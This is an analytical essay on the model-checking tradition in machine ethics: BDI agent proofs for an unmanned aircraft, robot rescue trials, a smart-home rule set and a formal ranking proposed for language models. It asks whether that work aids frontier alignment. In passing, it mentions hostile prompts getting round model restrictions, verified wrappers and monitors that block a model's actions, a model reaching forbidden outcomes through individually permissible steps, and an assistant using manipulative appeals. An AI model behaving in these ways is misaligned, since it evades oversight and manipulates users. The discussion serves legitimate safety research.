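# Does the model-checking tradition in machine ethics inform frontier AI alignment, or is it a dead end?

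## What is the model-checking tradition in machine ethics, and what would make it a dead end?

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take ethics into account when they choose actions. From about 2015, a small group of computer scientists in this field wrote decision-making programs that contain an explicit ranking of ethical principles. They then used model checking, an automatic method that explores every reachable state of a system, to prove that the programs follow the ranking. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, first at the University of Liverpool and later at Manchester, are at the centre of the group. Marija Slavkovik in Bergen, Alan Winfield at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and Matt Webster in Liverpool worked with them. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues proved that an agent of this kind picks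 the most ethical plan available, given its beliefs.

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers, users or society intend. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, which are large neural networks trained on text and other data. The two fields appear to share a goal, but the proofs covered small rule-based programs for robots and unmanned aircraft. A frontier model contains no list of rules that anyone could read, so it is unclear whether the proofs can help the people who align frontier models.

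### Machines that reason about right and wrong

In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) start from a classification by the philosopher James Moor. A system such as a fitness tracker has ethical effects without doing much reasoning. An implicitly ethical system behaves acceptably because its designers settled the ethics beforehand. An explicitly ethical system considers which of its options are right or wrong while it runs. A full moral agent would choose its own criteria of right and wrong, and most experts think no existing machine does that to any meaningful extent.

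The tradition builds explicitly ethical systems, though its members do not regard them as the ideal. Dennis and Slavkovik, in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong* (2018), say that implicitly ethical systems are clearly better where designers can build them, since the designers can evaluate the moral choices during development. They reserve explicit ethics for settings too unpredictable or complex for that. By this test, a general-purpose language model needs explicit ethics more than almost any robot does, because people put it to uses its developer never listed.

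Researchers also distinguish top-down systems, which apply an ethical theory that a programmer has encoded, from bottom-up systems, which learn ethical behaviour from data. Dennis and Fisher's systems are top-down. In the lecture slides *Explicitly Ethical Agent Reasoning*, Dennis asked how to classify a system that learns its behaviour from a reward its designers specify top-down. Current alignment practice roughly fits this description, so frontier models are harder to classify.

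*Safetywashing* (2024), an analysis of AI safety benchmarks, uses "machine ethics" in a different sense, for tests of how well models understand human moral norms and how harmfully they act in text-based games. Those tests involve no proofs. From here on, "the tradition" means the line of work in which researchers write out ethical reasoning and then verify it.

### Model checking

Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009), in *Model Checking*, describe the method they founded in the early 1980s. Its first input is a structure *M*, which consists of a finite set of states, a relation that fixes which state can follow which, and a labelling that lists the facts true in each state. Its second input is a formula *f* in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators for time, such as G for "always" and F for "at some moment". For example, "nothing bad ever happens" is written G¬bad. The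 checker determines whether *f* holds in *M*, starting from a state *s*.

Fisher and Dennis's tutorial *Verifiable Autonomy* uses a program small enough to check by hand. A variable *x* starts at a random whole number from 1 to 4. The program adds 1 while *x* is below 2, subtracts 1 while *x* is above 2, and stops when *x* is 2. This gives four states and four possible runs. Suppose the requirement is that *x* is never 3, written G¬(*x* = 3).

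| Starting value | Run | Is *x* ever 3? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 2 | no |
| 2 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 3, 2 | yes |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2 | yes |

The checker works through every possible run and stops if it finds a violation. It might return "4, then 3" as a counterexample, which shows the programmer how the property fails. Someone who tested the program twice and drew 1 and 2 would have missed the violation. If the programmer restricts the starting value to 1 or 2, the checker searches every run without finding a violation, which proves that the property holds for the restricted program.

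Model checking is hard to apply to large systems. A system of *n* components with *m* states each can have *mⁿ* states in total, and Clarke and colleagues call this state explosion the major problem of their field. Listing states one by one may be adequate for systems with about a million states. For larger systems, engineers use compact representations that handle many states at once, or they check an abstraction, a simplified version of the system that omits inessential detail. With these methods they have checked some systems with astronomically many states, mostly hardware, protocols and other designs whose structure they already understood.

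### Agents whose reasons a programmer wrote down

Dennis and Fisher check programs called BDI agents, whose decisions a programmer writes in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. *Verifying autonomous systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) gives a sample rule. If the agent has the goal of eating, believes it has money and believes it has no food, it adopts the goal of going to the shop, buys food, adopts the goal of going home, eats, and records a belief that it has eaten. A belief here is only an entry in a list that the program keeps, and an intention is only a goal with a stack of steps attached.

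Such an agent suits model checking because its decisions come from rules that can be listed, and because it receives information about the world as yes-or-no facts. Dennis's slides use an agent with two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is one. Only four inputs are possible (obstacle or none, path or none), and model checking tests whether the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The important case has both an obstacle and a path, because both rules apply and a programmer may have given priority to the wrong one.

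The group checks real agents with a tool called AJPF, which runs the agent's own program code on a modified Java virtual machine. The machine records each choice and can go back to explore the alternatives. Checking the code itself avoids the risk that a separate model of the program differs from the program, but it is slower. Fisher and Dennis report that it takes minutes or hours where ordinary model checkers take seconds. The ability to check the code remains a reason to build such agents. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) advises engineers to have symbolic components make an autonomous system's executive decisions so that they can verify those decisions, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) follows that advice in adopting a BDI agent. By contrast, Fisher, Dennis and Webster listed neural networks as early as 2013 among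 the systems whose reasons for acting are "often quite opaque" and which are therefore very hard to analyse.

In *Verifiable Autonomy*, a talk with the same title as the tutorial, Fisher (2015) says that proofs about a system verify "what it tries to do and why it decided to try", as opposed to what it does. For example, Fisher, Dennis and Webster proved that if a robot searching rubble for survivors believes it can leave an area, then it either believes it has found someone or believes the area is empty. The theorem holds even if a survivor lies where the sensors cannot reach, because it concerns the robot's choice given its information. The general safety property has the same form: if the agent believes that achieving some goal eventually leads to something bad, it never intends that goal.

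They defend this partly on practical grounds, since nobody has a precise model of the real world, and partly by analogy with people, whom we judge by whether they made the safest decision they could with what they knew. This is sensible, but it is a large concession, because the proofs address only whether the choices are right given the beliefs, not whether the beliefs are right.

In ethics, getting the system's beliefs right can be most of the difficulty. A rule about confidential information can't be applied until something has classified a document as confidential. This labelling step turns a real situation into the symbols that a formal rule refers to. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, make it a separate part of their design. A small, checkable ethical arbiter compares options using evidence from several other components, each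 responsible for one matter such as safety or privacy. The systems in the case studies they survey either gathered that evidence in very simple ways or were given it. Dennis and Slavkovik remark that researchers throughout the literature assume such information is available but seldom say so. The resulting proofs provide guarantees that hold only if the specification, the model of the world and the labels are right.

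### How developers align frontier models now

A developer first trains a neural network to predict huge amounts of text, which gives it broad abilities. Most alignment work comes afterwards. The developer trains the network on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the first model to score well on those predictions (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Developers also write principles in ordinary language. In constitutional AI, a model uses these principles to criticise and revise answers and to judge which of two answers is better, and the developer uses its judgements in further training. Before release, developers test the model, often by trying to provoke bad behaviour. After release, they monitor it and block some of its output.

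Training, written principles, testing and monitoring do not prove that a model will never behave in a given way. In *Formal Raising* (2026), Drechsler and Plump, who want to add formal ethical rules to the alignment process, point out that training can strongly discourage a behaviour and still leave some probability that it occurs. A formal invariant rules the behaviour out within the modelled system. Written principles have the same limit as training because they work through it, so a principle against manipulation yields a model that manipulates less often. Testing covers the prompts that testers thought of, and Drechsler and Plump cite work in which hostile prompts got round a model's restrictions and further training unintentionally weakened its safety. Monitoring can catch a violation as it happens, but it gives no assurance about situations that have not yet come up.

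They are advocates, but they are frank about the limits of their own approach. In one of their examples, an assistant can either press a user with misleading emotional appeals or lay out the facts and leave the decision to the user. Their checker selects the honest option, provided that something else has already labelled the emotional appeal as manipulation. If that label is wrong, the checker's decision may be bad even though it is formally correct.

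### Three claims that can come apart

The tradition could inform frontier alignment in three ways: its proof technique could apply to frontier models, parts of its design could be reused around them, and its lessons about specifying ethics could carry over. It is a dead end for this purpose only if all three fail. Showing that nobody can model-check a frontier model rules out only the first.

That claim would gain support if someone checked an ethically interesting property across all inputs to a frontier model, or to a finite abstraction that provably matches its behaviour. A proof about a toy network would count for little unless the computation required grew slowly enough with network size to make large networks feasible. The claim would lose support if every abstraction small enough to search left out the behaviour people care about, or if nobody could state the property in terms of raw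 text. A model with a limit on input length is finite in principle, so the dispute is about whether a searchable abstraction can preserve the relevant behaviour. Dennis and Fisher, two of the tradition's leaders, wrote in 2024 that formal verification of purely learned ethical systems "may currently be beyond our capabilities", and recommended testing for those systems.

Reusing the design is a more modest hope, and closer to the group's original work, which never tried to verify a whole system. In the 2013 architecture, the verified agent sits above a control layer that may contain neural networks, which engineers analyse and test. In the 2016 work, an unverified planner proposed plans and the agent chose among them. Replacing that planner with a language model would create a verified wrapper, a separate component, checked by formal methods, that inspects the model's actions and can block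 them. A wrapper with reliable labels that stopped violations in realistic work, while the combined system still finished its tasks, would be good evidence for reuse. Frequent mislabelling would count against it, as would a model that reached a forbidden outcome through steps that each looked permissible.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, contains evidence on both sides. Run-time monitoring is already used in production, though its guarantees extend only one or a few steps ahead. But automatic translation of ordinary language into formal rules tends to produce well-formed rules with the wrong meaning. Another important difficulty is that a language model has made most of the decisions before anything reaches a wrapper, whereas in the robots the written rules made the important decisions and the learned parts, if any, did the steering.

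The claim about lessons does not depend on the proof technique. For more than a decade the group has tried to write requirements precisely enough for a machine to check, and some of the problems they met have little to do with robots. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart-home controller whose rules looked straightforward but forbade evacuating a burning house, and they conclude that a system is not correct just because the people affected approve its rules. The claim would gain support if the principles that developers write for frontier models failed in similar ways, and if the tradition's remedies, such as ranking principles explicitly and checking specific scenarios, caught the failures. If learned models handled vague and conflicting principles well enough that an explicit ranking added nothing, the claim would be weaker. The lessons might also be true but redundant. Programmers in many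 fields know that a specification can be wrong, and alignment researchers could have learned this from them, so it matters whether they can learn anything more specific from machine ethics.

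## What has been proved about machines that make ethical choices?

In 2016, Dennis and colleagues gave an unmanned aircraft a way to choose among bad options and proved that it picks the least bad option it believes it has. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, had described the mechanism and a prototype written in a small programming language called Ethan. The group then applied similar proofs to a simulated robot, and later to the decision code of a real one.

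### An aircraft that runs out of plans

Most of the time the aircraft's agent does no ethical reasoning. A programmer supplies plans for ordinary flight, and Dennis and colleagues assume that these plans are ethical because they follow the Rules of the Air, the British code for pilots. The agent reasons about ethics only if it has no plan for its current goal or has tried one that doesn't seem to be working. It records the plans it has used for each goal so that it doesn't repeat them.

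This trigger is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Dennis and colleagues expect a good human pilot to break the Rules of the Air to save a life. Their agent would not do so while it had a lawful plan that seemed to be working, because it would never check whether that plan was the right one. The evidence that the ordinary plans are lawful is also incomplete. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues model-checked a basic control system for an unmanned aircraft against "a selected subset" of the rules.

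Once ethical reasoning starts, the agent sends a separate planner its goal and the ethical principles that matter in the current situation. The planner returns new plans, each annotated with the principles it risks violating. The agent then compares the plans. Dennis and colleagues wrote a stand-in for each test scenario, which returned a fixed list of already annotated plans, rather than building a general planner.

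The agent compares plans using its ethical policy, which ranks principles by how bad it is to violate them. Harm to people is worst, followed by harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. The agent can't apply "do not harm people" directly, because what harms people depends on the situation. For example, moving ten metres to the left may be dangerous on the ground but harmless in the air. So the programmer writes a concrete policy for each phase of flight, made up of entries of the form E(*c*, *φ*, *i*). An entry means that in context *c* the outcome *φ* violates a principle, and that the violation has rank *i*, where higher ranks are worse.

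The rule compares two plans by counting the violations at each rank, starting from the worst. At the first rank where the counts differ, the plan with fewer violations is more ethical. If the counts never differ, the plans are equally ethical. One violation at rank 4 therefore outweighs any number at rank 3. The rule also ignores the degree of a violation, so hitting one person counts the same as hitting a crowd. The annotations cannot express how likely a violation is.

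The roboticist Ronald Arkin and his colleagues had earlier proposed an ethical governor for military aircraft, which vetoes unethical plans. A veto doesn't help much when every plan violates something, so Dennis and colleagues let their agent violate a principle when no available plan is more ethical. They drew their test scenarios from conversations with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead, there are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the right-hand side. Violations are ranked by severity, with 1 for damaging the unmanned aircraft, 2 for hitting airport hardware, 3 for hitting people and 4 for hitting a manned aircraft. The agent turns left, which risks violations at ranks 1 and 2, because turning right risks violations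 at ranks 1 and 3 and continuing straight on risks one at rank 4.

Even an example this small contains slips. The annotation for turning right omits the runway lights on that side, though this makes no difference. More seriously, the printed program numbers the four principles in reverse order, with 4 for damage to the unmanned aircraft and 1 for hitting a manned one, probably because two numbering conventions were mixed up. If the agent interpreted those numbers according to the definition, it would steer straight at the manned aircraft, and a proof that it follows its ranking would still succeed.

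### What the model checker proved

The proof in the 2013 paper concerns a different emergency, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on. The agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The lawful plan has failed, so the agent calls the planner, which returns three plans.

| Plan | Principles it risks violating |
| --- | --- |
| Turn left | the turn-right rule (*φ*₁, rank 2) |
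| Return to base | do not collide with aircraft (*φ*₄, rank 4) |
| Emergency landing | the 500-foot rule (*φ*₂, rank 2), do not collide with objects on the ground (*φ*₃, rank 3), do not collide with aircraft (*φ*₄, rank 4) |

Dennis and colleagues let the intruder appear or disappear at any point, so that any plan might succeed or fail, and the checker explored every resulting sequence. They verified four formulas:

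- G(B concern(*φ*₁) → B others_violate(*φ*₁, *φ*₂, *φ*₃, *φ*₄))
- G(B concern(*φ*₂) → B others_violate(*φ*₂, *φ*₃, *φ*₄))
- G(B concern(*φ*₃) → B others_violate(*φ*₃, *φ*₄))
- G(B concern(*φ*₄) → B others_violate(*φ*₄))

G means "always", as before, and B means "the agent believes". The term concern(*φ*) is true when the selected plan violates *φ*, and others_violate(…) is true when every untried plan violates at least one principle in the brackets. In words, whenever the selected plan violates a principle, every untried plan violates one at least as serious.

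A reader can confirm this by hand. The agent turns left first, which violates *φ*₁, while both remaining plans violate *φ*₄. If turning left fails, the agent returns to base, which violates *φ*₄, as does the only other plan left, the emergency landing. If the agent reaches the emergency landing, no untried plans remain and the formulas hold trivially.

The checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds per formula on a desktop computer. Dennis and colleagues called the work preliminary and left open how well it would scale. They also had to add beliefs and rules to the program only so the checker could refer to them, which they considered undesirable because such additions could change how the program runs.

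The 2016 study makes the more general claim that the agent executes, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". The property is that whenever the agent selects plan *p*, no available plan *q* is more ethical than *p* under the policy, given the violations the agent believes each plan involves. Dennis's 2023 lecture slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, list how the group generated cases for the checker. In one set of checks, the plans were anonymous and the checker tried every combination of violated principles. In another, the group fixed the plans and their consequences, varied which plans were available, and confirmed that the aircraft lands on a road only if it has no field to land in. They also varied whether each plan succeeded, as in 2013. The checks with anonymous plans are the most convincing because they do not depend on a scenario the researchers made up.

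### One emergency worked by hand

In another of the 2013 scenarios the aircraft is low on fuel and can't find a safe place to land. The planner returns three options.

| Plan | Principles it risks violating, with ranks |
| --- | --- |
| Field with overhead power lines | damage to critical infrastructure (4), collision with objects on the ground (3), the 500-foot rule (2), damage to own aircraft (1) |
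| Field with people in it | collision with people (5), the 500-foot rule (2) |
| Empty public road | damage to critical infrastructure (4), the 500-foot rule (2) |

Only the field with people has a violation at rank 5, so it is the worst plan. The other two each have one violation at rank 4. At rank 3, the field with power lines has a violation and the road has none, so the road is the most ethical plan and the agent lands there. The guarantee is that no plan on the list ranks above the road, given these annotations and this policy.

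The example also shows why the 2016 claim needed more than the four formulas of 2013. Suppose a faulty agent chose the field with power lines. That plan's worst violation has rank 4, and both other plans violate something at rank 4 or above. Formulas like those of 2013 would all be true, even though the road is the better choice. Dennis and colleagues said that further, similar properties could establish that the agent always chooses the best plan.

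If the agent instead believes the second field is empty, although there are still people in it, the plan loses its "collision with people" annotation and is left with a single violation at rank 2.

| Plan | Ranks the agent believes it would violate | Ranks it would in fact violate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Field with overhead power lines | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |
| Field with people in it | 2 | 5, 2 |
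| Empty public road | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |

The agent lands in the occupied field, possibly killing people. The property still holds, because the agent chose the most ethical plan available according to its beliefs. It believed that landing in the field violated only a rank-2 principle and that each alternative violated a rank-4 principle. A checker that tries every combination of violated principles has examined this one and correctly found nothing wrong. It has only the list of violations, so it cannot detect that the list is false.

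This guarantee holds only if the labels are correct, and here one of them is wrong. A proof about the people in the field would need an added premise such as G(B empty(field) → empty(field)), which means that the field is empty whenever the agent believes it is. Model checking the agent can't establish that premise, because its truth depends on the cameras, the maps and the planner's annotations.

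The proof is still useful because, after such an accident, it would let investigators rule out a fault in how the program compares plans. But a regulator deciding whether the aircraft may fly will also want to know how often the agent misjudges whether a field is empty, and the proof doesn't help estimate that.

### A robot that simulates before it acts

The annotations for the aircraft's planner were written in advance. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a robot that predicts the consequences of its actions itself, using a component called a consequence engine. Winfield and two colleagues had built the original engine for e-pucks, which are small, simple robots. One e-puck had to reach a target without falling into a hole. Other e-pucks stood in for people heading for the hole, and the first e-puck could save them by moving into their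 path, because they were programmed to avoid obstacles.

Before the robot acts, the engine simulates every available action and scores the outcome for each actor. In the scheme that Winfield and his colleagues suggested, an actor scores 0 if it is safe, 4 if it is in a collision and 10 if it falls into the hole. Let cost(*h*, *a*) be the sum of the scores for actor *h* if the robot takes action *a*. In the version that Dennis and colleagues wrote for verification, the engine filters the set of actions *A* twice:

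- *A*₁ = the actions in *A* with the lowest cost(human, *a*)
- *A*₂ = the actions in *A*₁ with the lowest cost(robot, *a*)

The robot then takes the action in *A*₂ that brings it closest to its target. Suppose a person will fall into the hole if the robot drives on (10 for the person, 0 for the robot), but the two will bump into each other if it blocks the way (4 for each). The filter for humans removes driving on before the engine uses the robot's own score. People therefore always take priority, which is sometimes too strict. As Dennis and colleagues acknowledge, the engine cannot express that a robot may come slightly too close to someone in order to avoid its own destruction.

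Dennis and colleagues first checked the engine on a 5 × 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two people, H1 and H2, start along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each person has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the robot and H2, and the robot can't reach H2 without falling in itself. They could prove a weaker property, which Dennis later put into words: if the robot can always find a safe path to a person it believes to be in danger, that person does not fall into the hole.

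They then exported the model to PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities. In the model, H1 never falls into the hole, and H2 falls in with probability 0.71875.

That figure is exact, but it depends heavily on a detail of the program. The robot's first move always takes it to the far corner, which is the safe square closest to its target. By the time H2 is in danger, the hole is in the way. Dennis and colleagues note that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally close squares. The move to the far corner also looks like an example of a limitation they list separately, which is that the engine looks only one action ahead and can't tell when a harmless move will leave it with only harmful ones.

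The grid results also differ widely from those of the physical robots. With two "people" in danger, the original e-puck saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. In the grid, at least one person always stays out of the hole, and by simple arithmetic both do about 28% of the time. Dennis and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the crudeness of the grid, where a robot can cross the whole world in one step. The people also moved differently in the two versions. So an exact calculation on a simplified world poorly predicted how often the real robot would succeed, and it took the physical runs to show the size of the error.

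Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without modelling a specific environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. The checker went through all 2¹⁶ (65,536) combinations. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will leave the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. They proved similar properties for the other outcomes. For example, if the selected action puts the robot in the hole, each alternative puts the human or the robot in the hole or involves the human in a collision.

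These are good results about the engine's priorities, but they would hold even if H2 fell into the hole most of the time, because by then every action the robot has left would lead to the same outcome.

### Real robots

The group's earlier proofs did not apply directly to software running on a machine. The e-puck's software was in Python, and the group had to rewrite the engine before their checker could handle it. *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes the aircraft agent of 2016 as an "entirely hypothetical system". Bremner and colleagues set out to verify the decision code of a working robot. They wrote a Python library for BDI agents, used it to program the robot's ethical decisions, and built a tool that automatically translates that code into a model for the checker. The translation works only for code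 in a restricted form, and it treats the surrounding Python program as a black box. For full assurance, they recommend a checker that works on Python directly.

The 2019 design can also generate rescue tasks itself, whereas a component that only vetoes tasks can't rescue anyone unless another part of the robot proposes a rescue. The robot first simulates the tasks that its ordinary controller suggests. If all of them leave a person too close to danger, a planner generates three more, each of which sends the robot to a point on the person's predicted path. The robot simulates these too and picks the best task from both sets. A recorder logs each decision and the reasoning behind it so that people can inspect them later.

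Bremner and colleagues used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as their ethical code: protect humans, obey them unless that endangers a human, and protect yourself unless that conflicts with the other two. They wanted a simple, familiar ranking to test their system, and they don't defend the laws as ethics. The robot compares two tasks first on how close the person comes to danger, then on how far the robot ends up from where a person ordered it to go, then on the danger to the robot. The comparisons use thresholds, so two tasks that both keep the person far enough from danger count as equally safe.

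In the trials, two small humanoid NAO robots moved around an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One ran the ethical software and the other played the person. The arena contained a "dangerous" object and a "safe" one, and overhead tracking with four cameras supplied everyone's position. The robot behaved as intended in all five of the experiments:

- With a goal at the dangerous object and no order to go there, it went to the safe object.
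- When ordered to the dangerous object, it went.
- When the "person" walked towards the dangerous object, it intercepted them and then carried on to the safe one.
- When the "person" was in danger and had also ordered the robot to the dangerous object, it intercepted them first and obeyed the order afterwards.
- With an extra rule that favours waiting longer at the interception point, it intercepted the "person" later and closer to the danger.

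For each experiment, Bremner and colleagues report one demonstration, which they describe as representative of several, but they give no success rates. The trials therefore show that the mechanism can work on a physical robot, but give little idea of how reliably. The simulation misjudged travel times, so the robot came at the "person" from the side in some runs. Encouragingly, the rescue still worked because the robot kept replanning. However, the experimenters had told the robot which object was dangerous, and the "person" walked at about half the robot's speed and stopped whenever the robot came within half a metre, whereas a real pedestrian might walk round it.

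Bremner and colleagues had the model checker supply every possible result of every comparison between tasks, and they verified one property for each law. For the first law, they verified that if the robot selects task 1, then either task 1 does not put the person in significant danger or task 2 puts them in greater danger.

| Tasks compared | Assumptions about the comparisons | States | Time per property |
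| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | none | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| 3 | none | not completed | stopped after a week |
| 3 | comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Bremner and colleagues added the assumption of consistency when they also tried to prove that the robot always selects some task. The checker quickly found a counterexample. If the inputs can be anything, task 1 may beat task 2, task 2 may beat task 3 and task 3 may beat task 1, so there is no best task and the robot selects none. Real distances don't behave like that, so the researchers ruled out such inputs, which also made the search small enough to finish. They point out that nothing guarantees assumptions of this kind, and suggest a monitor that watches the deployed robot and reacts if the assumptions fail.

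Adding one task multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400 and the running time by more than 5,000, even with the helpful assumption. The tool accounts for some of the slowness. Bremner and colleagues ran AJPF on a model of the code, so the checks were slow without the benefit of verifying the code itself. A better tool would reduce the running times, but the number of combinations would still grow in the same way.

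The proofs also cover only three tasks, whereas the robot compared five in the rescue trials: the two objects and three interception points. Bremner and colleagues argue that three are enough because the planner adds three, but the robot compares those alongside the original two. The result may well extend to five, since the program compares tasks in pairs, but the checker did not verify this.

The thresholds are also outside the proof. Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that part of the robot's ethics is in these numbers. They treated any task that kept the person at least 1.5 metres from the danger as safe enough, and reduced this to 1 metre for the last experiment. The checker takes the result of each comparison with the threshold as an input, so the proof would be the same if the threshold were ten centimetres.

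### What the guarantee covers

Each theorem starts with a finite list of options, a statement of what is wrong with each option (or of which option does better on each measure), and a fixed order of priority. It proves that the program never selects an option ranked below another on the list, for every combination of inputs that the checker generated. The published checks cover three plans and four principles in 54 states for the aircraft of 2013, four abstract actions for the consequence engine, and two or three tasks for the NAO robot, with about 1.7 million states in the largest case. Researchers verified only the decision modules, not the cameras, simulators, planners or motors.

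The theorem protects people only if the statements about each option are true and the robot's actions turn out roughly as predicted. The ranking also has to be good, and Dennis and Fisher accept that some ethical dilemmas have no agreed solution. Finally, the list has to contain an acceptable option, because the agent chooses the "most ethical available plan" only from those the planner returned. If the planner in the fuel emergency had overlooked an empty field two kilometres away, the agent would have landed on the road and the proof would still have been valid.

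The designers must also know in advance every kind of situation the system will meet. Dennis and colleagues assumed in 2013 that the aircraft is always in exactly one context and that its designer has listed every context. If two contexts overlap, one policy may rank *φ*₁ below *φ*₂ and the other may rank *φ*₁ below *φ*₃. The agent then can't choose between a plan that violates *φ*₂ and one that violates *φ*₃, because nothing settles which violation is worse. For unlisted contexts, they proposed that the aircraft query a separate program that has information about the local situation and can report what counts as harm there. They left that program to future work.

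## Can ethical requirements be written precisely enough to check?

A proof that a program follows its rules is useful only if the rules mean what their authors intended. This is easy to get wrong. When Dennis and Fisher wrote ethical rules for a smart home, the rules forbade it to evacuate people from a fire at night.

### The house that could not evacuate

Many ethical dilemmas have no agreed answer, so designers often ask the people affected what they value, write the answers as explicit rules and have those people approve them. Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to show that the resulting system still needs verification, although one could argue that it is correct by construction.

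The house follows the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology for actions with both good and bad consequences. The action must do more good than harm. The agent must intend some good and no harm, and the harm must not be the means to the good. The formal version gives each outcome a utility, positive for good outcomes and negative for bad ones. A harm counts as the means to a good if the good would not have happened without the harm.

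The house can turn on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both, or do neither. People can see when the lights are on or it is daytime. If they can see and the house attempts an evacuation, they leave and are then safe. Safety has a utility of 10, and having the lights on has a utility of −1 because it uses resources. If every other outcome has a utility of zero, a reader can work through the four options by hand.

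| Option during a fire at night | What happens | Total utility | Why the rules forbid it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do nothing | people stay in the house | 0 | the total is not above zero |
| Turn on the lights | people can see but stay | −1 | the total is below zero |
| Attempt an evacuation | people can't see, so they stay | 0 | the total is not above zero |
| Do both | people leave and are safe | 9 | a harm (lights on) is the means to a good |

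A small waste of electricity therefore blocks the evacuation, because nobody could leave without the light. Dennis and Fisher admit they did not fully understand the condition about means when they wrote the model. They argue that many people asked to approve the rules would have missed the problem too, since each rule looks like common sense. Even the system's developers could not agree on a fix. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards moving the −1 from "lights on" to a separate outcome, resource consumption, which isn't a means to anything.

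That change satisfies the condition about means, but the doctrine also requires an intended good, which the paper's simplified model lacks. Its specification, only a few lines long, lists "people leave the house" as the intended outcome of an evacuation but assigns the utility of 10 to "people are safe". The house therefore intends nothing of positive value and is still not permitted to evacuate.

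### Checking the rules as well as the program

Dennis and Fisher divide the properties they have verified into two categories. The first covers whether a program correctly implements its ethical theory, which often means that it always chooses the least unethical option according to that theory. Their example is the proof that the NAO robot follows the order of Asimov's laws. They point out that this proof does not establish whether the laws match anyone's values.

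The second category tests the rules themselves, using scenarios in which people already know what should happen. For the smart home, Dennis and Fisher checked whether the house always evacuates if there is a fire, whatever else is true, and found a counterexample in which the fire happens at night. Engineers call the first kind of check verification (checking that the system meets its specification) and the second validation (checking that the specification itself is right).

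Scenario checks are the more useful kind for frontier models. They need only a situation and an agreed answer, so a developer can run them as ordinary tests on a system that nobody can verify. But they can't settle cases people disagree about. In the best-known trolley problem, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person and saves five. People disagree about what to do in many such problems, and small changes in presentation alter their answers. A system could pass every uncontroversial scenario and still handle the contested ones badly.

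Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that, after years of verifying ethical reasoning, they had never systematically worked out which properties an ethical reasoner should have. They challenge the field to start doing so, and regard their own two categories as first steps. They also imagine a system that learns its users' values, writes them as symbolic rules, rechecks them against standard scenarios while it runs, and flags any preference that seems contrary to standard ethics. Building such a system would first require agreement on the scenarios.

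### The same ranking, proposed for language models

Drechsler and Plump cite the 2016 aircraft study and propose a similar ranking for language models. They start from "model raising", the idea that developers should teach a model values from the beginning of training instead of adding them at the end. They propose extending this to "formal raising", in which developers write some of those values as properties a machine can check.

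Their ethical model is a list of triples (*P*, *π*, *h*), where *P* is a property such as truthfulness, *π* is its priority, and *h* records whether it is a hard rule. A program compares candidate actions much as the aircraft agent compared plans. It picks the action with fewer violations at the highest priority where the counts differ. Unlike the aircraft agent, it also rejects any action that violates a hard rule whenever an alternative violates none.

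In the main example, an attacker asks where someone is. Telling the truth violates protection of life (priority 100), and giving false information violates truthfulness (priority 50). The program compares the number of violations at each priority, starting with the highest, so it selects the lie. This exception follows from the ranking, so the specification doesn't need a rule such as "lying is allowed if it protects life". The program can still report that the lie violated truthfulness. Ranking is better than a long list of exceptions, because anyone who disagrees with the result can see which priority to change. The example is artificially narrow, though, because it omits the option of declining to answer, which would presumably violate neither property and rank above both options.

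If two actions have the same number of violations at every priority, the program reports that it cannot decide. The system can then ask a person, add another property or choose on non-ethical grounds. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-break would give a false impression of certainty, and they want developers to use undecided cases to find gaps in the specification. The program flags only ties, so if the ranking favours the wrong action, the program selects it without warning.

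Drechsler and Plump's own illustrative ranking contains such a case. Non-discrimination is a hard rule and protection of life is not, so if the only way to save someone involves a discriminatory criterion, the program would let them die. They illustrate the hard rule with a choice between discrimination and a minor inconvenience, where it gives a sensible answer. They stress that the ordering is not a universal ethical truth, and they probably did not intend this consequence. But a reader can find it in the table within a few minutes, which is a good argument for writing rankings down, since the same priority would be much harder to discover inside a trained network.

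The definitions cause a different problem. The table defines privacy as avoiding "unjustified disclosure of private information". In one example, disclosing confidential information prevents serious harm, and the program chooses disclosure because serious harm has priority 90 and privacy has priority 40. But if preventing the harm justifies the disclosure, then the disclosure doesn't violate privacy under that definition, and the ranking has no conflict to resolve because the case was already decided when someone judged whether the disclosure was "unjustified".

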